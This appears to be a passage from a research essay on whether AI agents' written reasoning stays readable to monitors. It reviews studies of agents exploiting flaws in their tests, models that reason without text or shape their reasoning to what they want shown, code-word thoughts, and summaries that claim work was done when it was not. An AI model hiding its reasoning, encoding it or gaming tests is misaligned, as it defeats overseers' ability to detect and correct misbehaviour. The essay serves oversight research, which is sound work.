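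OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses a narrower definition, the ability of a monitor to predict a particular property of an agent's behavior. Its 13 evaluations cover 24 environments, some of which involve tools, and they work in three ways:

- *Intervention.* The researchers change something in the environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find evidence in the reasoning of why the behavior changed.
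- *Process.* Experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome property.* The researchers measure something about the result, such as whether a coding agent exploited a flaw in its tests, and the monitor has to predict it.

OpenAI reports a score called G-mean². In its standard form, this is

(share of positive cases that the monitor detects) × (share of negative cases that it clears).

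A monitor that detects 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest attempts scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). One that flags every attempt as cheating scores zero because it clears no honest ones. Simple agreement, the measure in Li and colleagues' jury experiment, does not guard against such indiscriminate flagging.

In almost every setting, monitoring by reading the reasoning worked much better than reading only the actions and final outputs, and longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the academic version of the study, describes frontier models as generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

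These results support an optimistic view of learned reasoning. OpenAI argues that reinforcement learning searches for thoughts that help the model reach a high reward, so the thoughts should contain reasoning the model uses. Hard tasks then give some protection, since the model can't drop steps it still needs to write down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, likewise treats reasoning in human language as an unusual opportunity for oversight, but warns that it is imperfect and may be fragile. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that recent incidents of AI misbehavior left a lot of evidence in reasoning traces and logs.

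The argument is stronger for some kinds of information than for others. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates *process*, the steps a model took, from *influence*, the reason it gave a certain answer. A model may have to write out a calculation to solve a problem without having to write why it preferred one acceptable answer to another. Mouseli and Moayedi's file-archiving agents, for example, needed their thoughts but followed the plan in them more than the stated facts. A monitor could have predicted an agent's next command from such a thought and still have been wrong about what led to that command.

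Thought length matters for the same reason. The agents in ALFWorld and WebShop usually write a few sentences before an easy step, whereas the case for monitorability rests mainly on long reasoning about hard problems. OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation and sometimes performs slightly worse. OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, and one deviated noticeably from the trend, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

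Follow-up questions can give monitors more text to read. When OpenAI asked models afterwards whether they had used a hint or done something questionable, monitors that read the reasoning behind the reply got more information than monitors that read only the reply. Text written after the fact can therefore be informative, especially when it isn't addressed to the person who asked.

### Solving problems without written reasoning

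Hard tasks protect legibility less as models come to need less text to solve them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

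One of AISI's tests measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems estimated to take such a student up to about six minutes.

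OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes models' ability to reason without a chain of thought partly to better pretraining. Base models with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, are better at this kind of reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improve it. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and this ability. If the correlation holds, legibility can decline even when developers never train on the chain of thought.

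GPT-6 Astra is an example of such a decline. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary, quotes the model's system card, in which OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehavior than that of earlier models. According to Mills (2026) in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors and that this was unintentional.

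For agents, this should mean that more decisions need no thought, like putting the mug on the desk. The thoughts that accompany these decisions could remain readable, because a model can reproduce the style of its training data whether or not it needs the content. But the outcome reward would have even less influence on what the thoughts contain.

OpenAI's lifecycle study also measured *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its reasoning. High controllability is a bad sign for monitoring because the text then depends more on what the model aims to show. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little of this control and that it decreased with more post-training. The lifecycle study, from November, found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase it. Both results can hold, since the effects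 can vary with the model and training data, but it no longer seems safe for developers to assume that controllability will be low.

The finding about model-generated data is particularly relevant to agents that learn from their own trajectories, although such data includes much more than an agent's own successful attempts. Training on finished reasoning may teach a model what reasoning is supposed to look like, making it easier to produce on request, but this is a guess. OpenAI itself calls controllability and reasoning without text imperfect proxies for monitorability.

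### Rewarding information instead of appearance

Training can also favor legible reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards thoughts for being informative about the model's own output. The reward uses mutual information, which Wang and colleagues used in *RAGEN-2* to relate thoughts to situations. For an agent, the corresponding quantity would be the information a thought carries about the action, such as the 0.36 bits in the dishwasher example.

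The method needs no monitor and no labels, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular reader. The researchers first applied it to three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through earlier training, such as training to compress the reasoning, and monitorability improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the answers depend more on the reasoning.

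Mutual information doesn't require English, however. An agent that wrote "marinade" whenever it was about to open the dishwasher and "vantage" before anything else would score well, and so would one that named its next action at the end of every thought. Bakker and Anwar's improvements with actual monitors suggest that their models did not simply invent a code, but a developer who used this reward would still have to test legibility separately.

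### Summaries as training data

Outsiders often cannot obtain the original reasoning text of a commercial model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the access to reasoning that developers offered in May 2026. OpenAI provided summaries of the reasoning and the number of reasoning tokens, but not the tokens themselves. Anthropic's software had settings for the full text and for a model-written summary, but its Fable and Mythos models omitted the reasoning by default. Google displayed the thinking process in one of its developer consoles.

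Someone who records an agent through such a service may therefore get a trajectory with real observations and actions but rewritten thoughts. Suppose the agent has to buy three lamps and writes:

> The first shop charges 3 × 18.40 + 6 for delivery = 61.20. The second charges 3 × 17.90 + 9 for delivery = 62.70. I'll order from the first.

The summary might be "I compared the total prices and the first shop is cheaper," which is true and easier to read than the original thought. But the original agent made its choice after doing the calculation, and the trajectory now shows that choice following only a report of the calculation. If z is the original thought and s the summary, the student learns p(s | history) and p(action | history, s), although the agent chose the action in response to z.

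A student trained this way may learn to do the sum internally, guess from a cue such as the lower delivery charge, or claim to have compared the prices when it has not. It writes the same sentence in each case, and outcome filtering keeps that sentence whenever the chosen shop happens to be cheaper. Bhambri and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since most of their models performed worse after training on summaries than on R1's full reasoning, though the shorter text could also have caused the difference.

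Summaries also make the training data only partly self-generated. If a customer fine-tunes a commercial model on trajectories recorded from that same model, the model chose the actions, but a summarizer wrote the thoughts. An audit of those data would partly measure how well the summarizer writes text that fits the actions. If the reasoning is missing, the customer must choose between training on actions alone and adding thoughts written in hindsight. A developer with access to the full reasoning can avoid this problem by training on the originals and using summaries only for display to readers. Even then, the token count is a useful warning to readers, because a 60-token summary of 3,000 tokens of reasoning must have left nearly everything out.

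### Readable thoughts and reliable thoughts

In Bhambri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini's explanations are readable but are not reliable accounts of how the answers came about. DeepSeek-R1 produced the answers, but the prompt told GPT-4o-mini that it had answered the question correctly and asked for the reasoning behind its answer. Readers rated the explanations 4.29 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its answer, and they had no way to tell from the text that a different model had written the explanations.

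Suppose that an agent trained with a length penalty writes "pl++ dw" before it opens the dishwasher. After studying many kitchens, a researcher works out that "pl++" means a lot of dirty plates and "dw" means the dishwasher. When the researcher changes only "pl++" to "pl0", the agent opens the cupboard instead, and the same edit has the same effect in almost every kitchen. The note is illegible to a newcomer, but it reliably identifies a consideration that determined the action.
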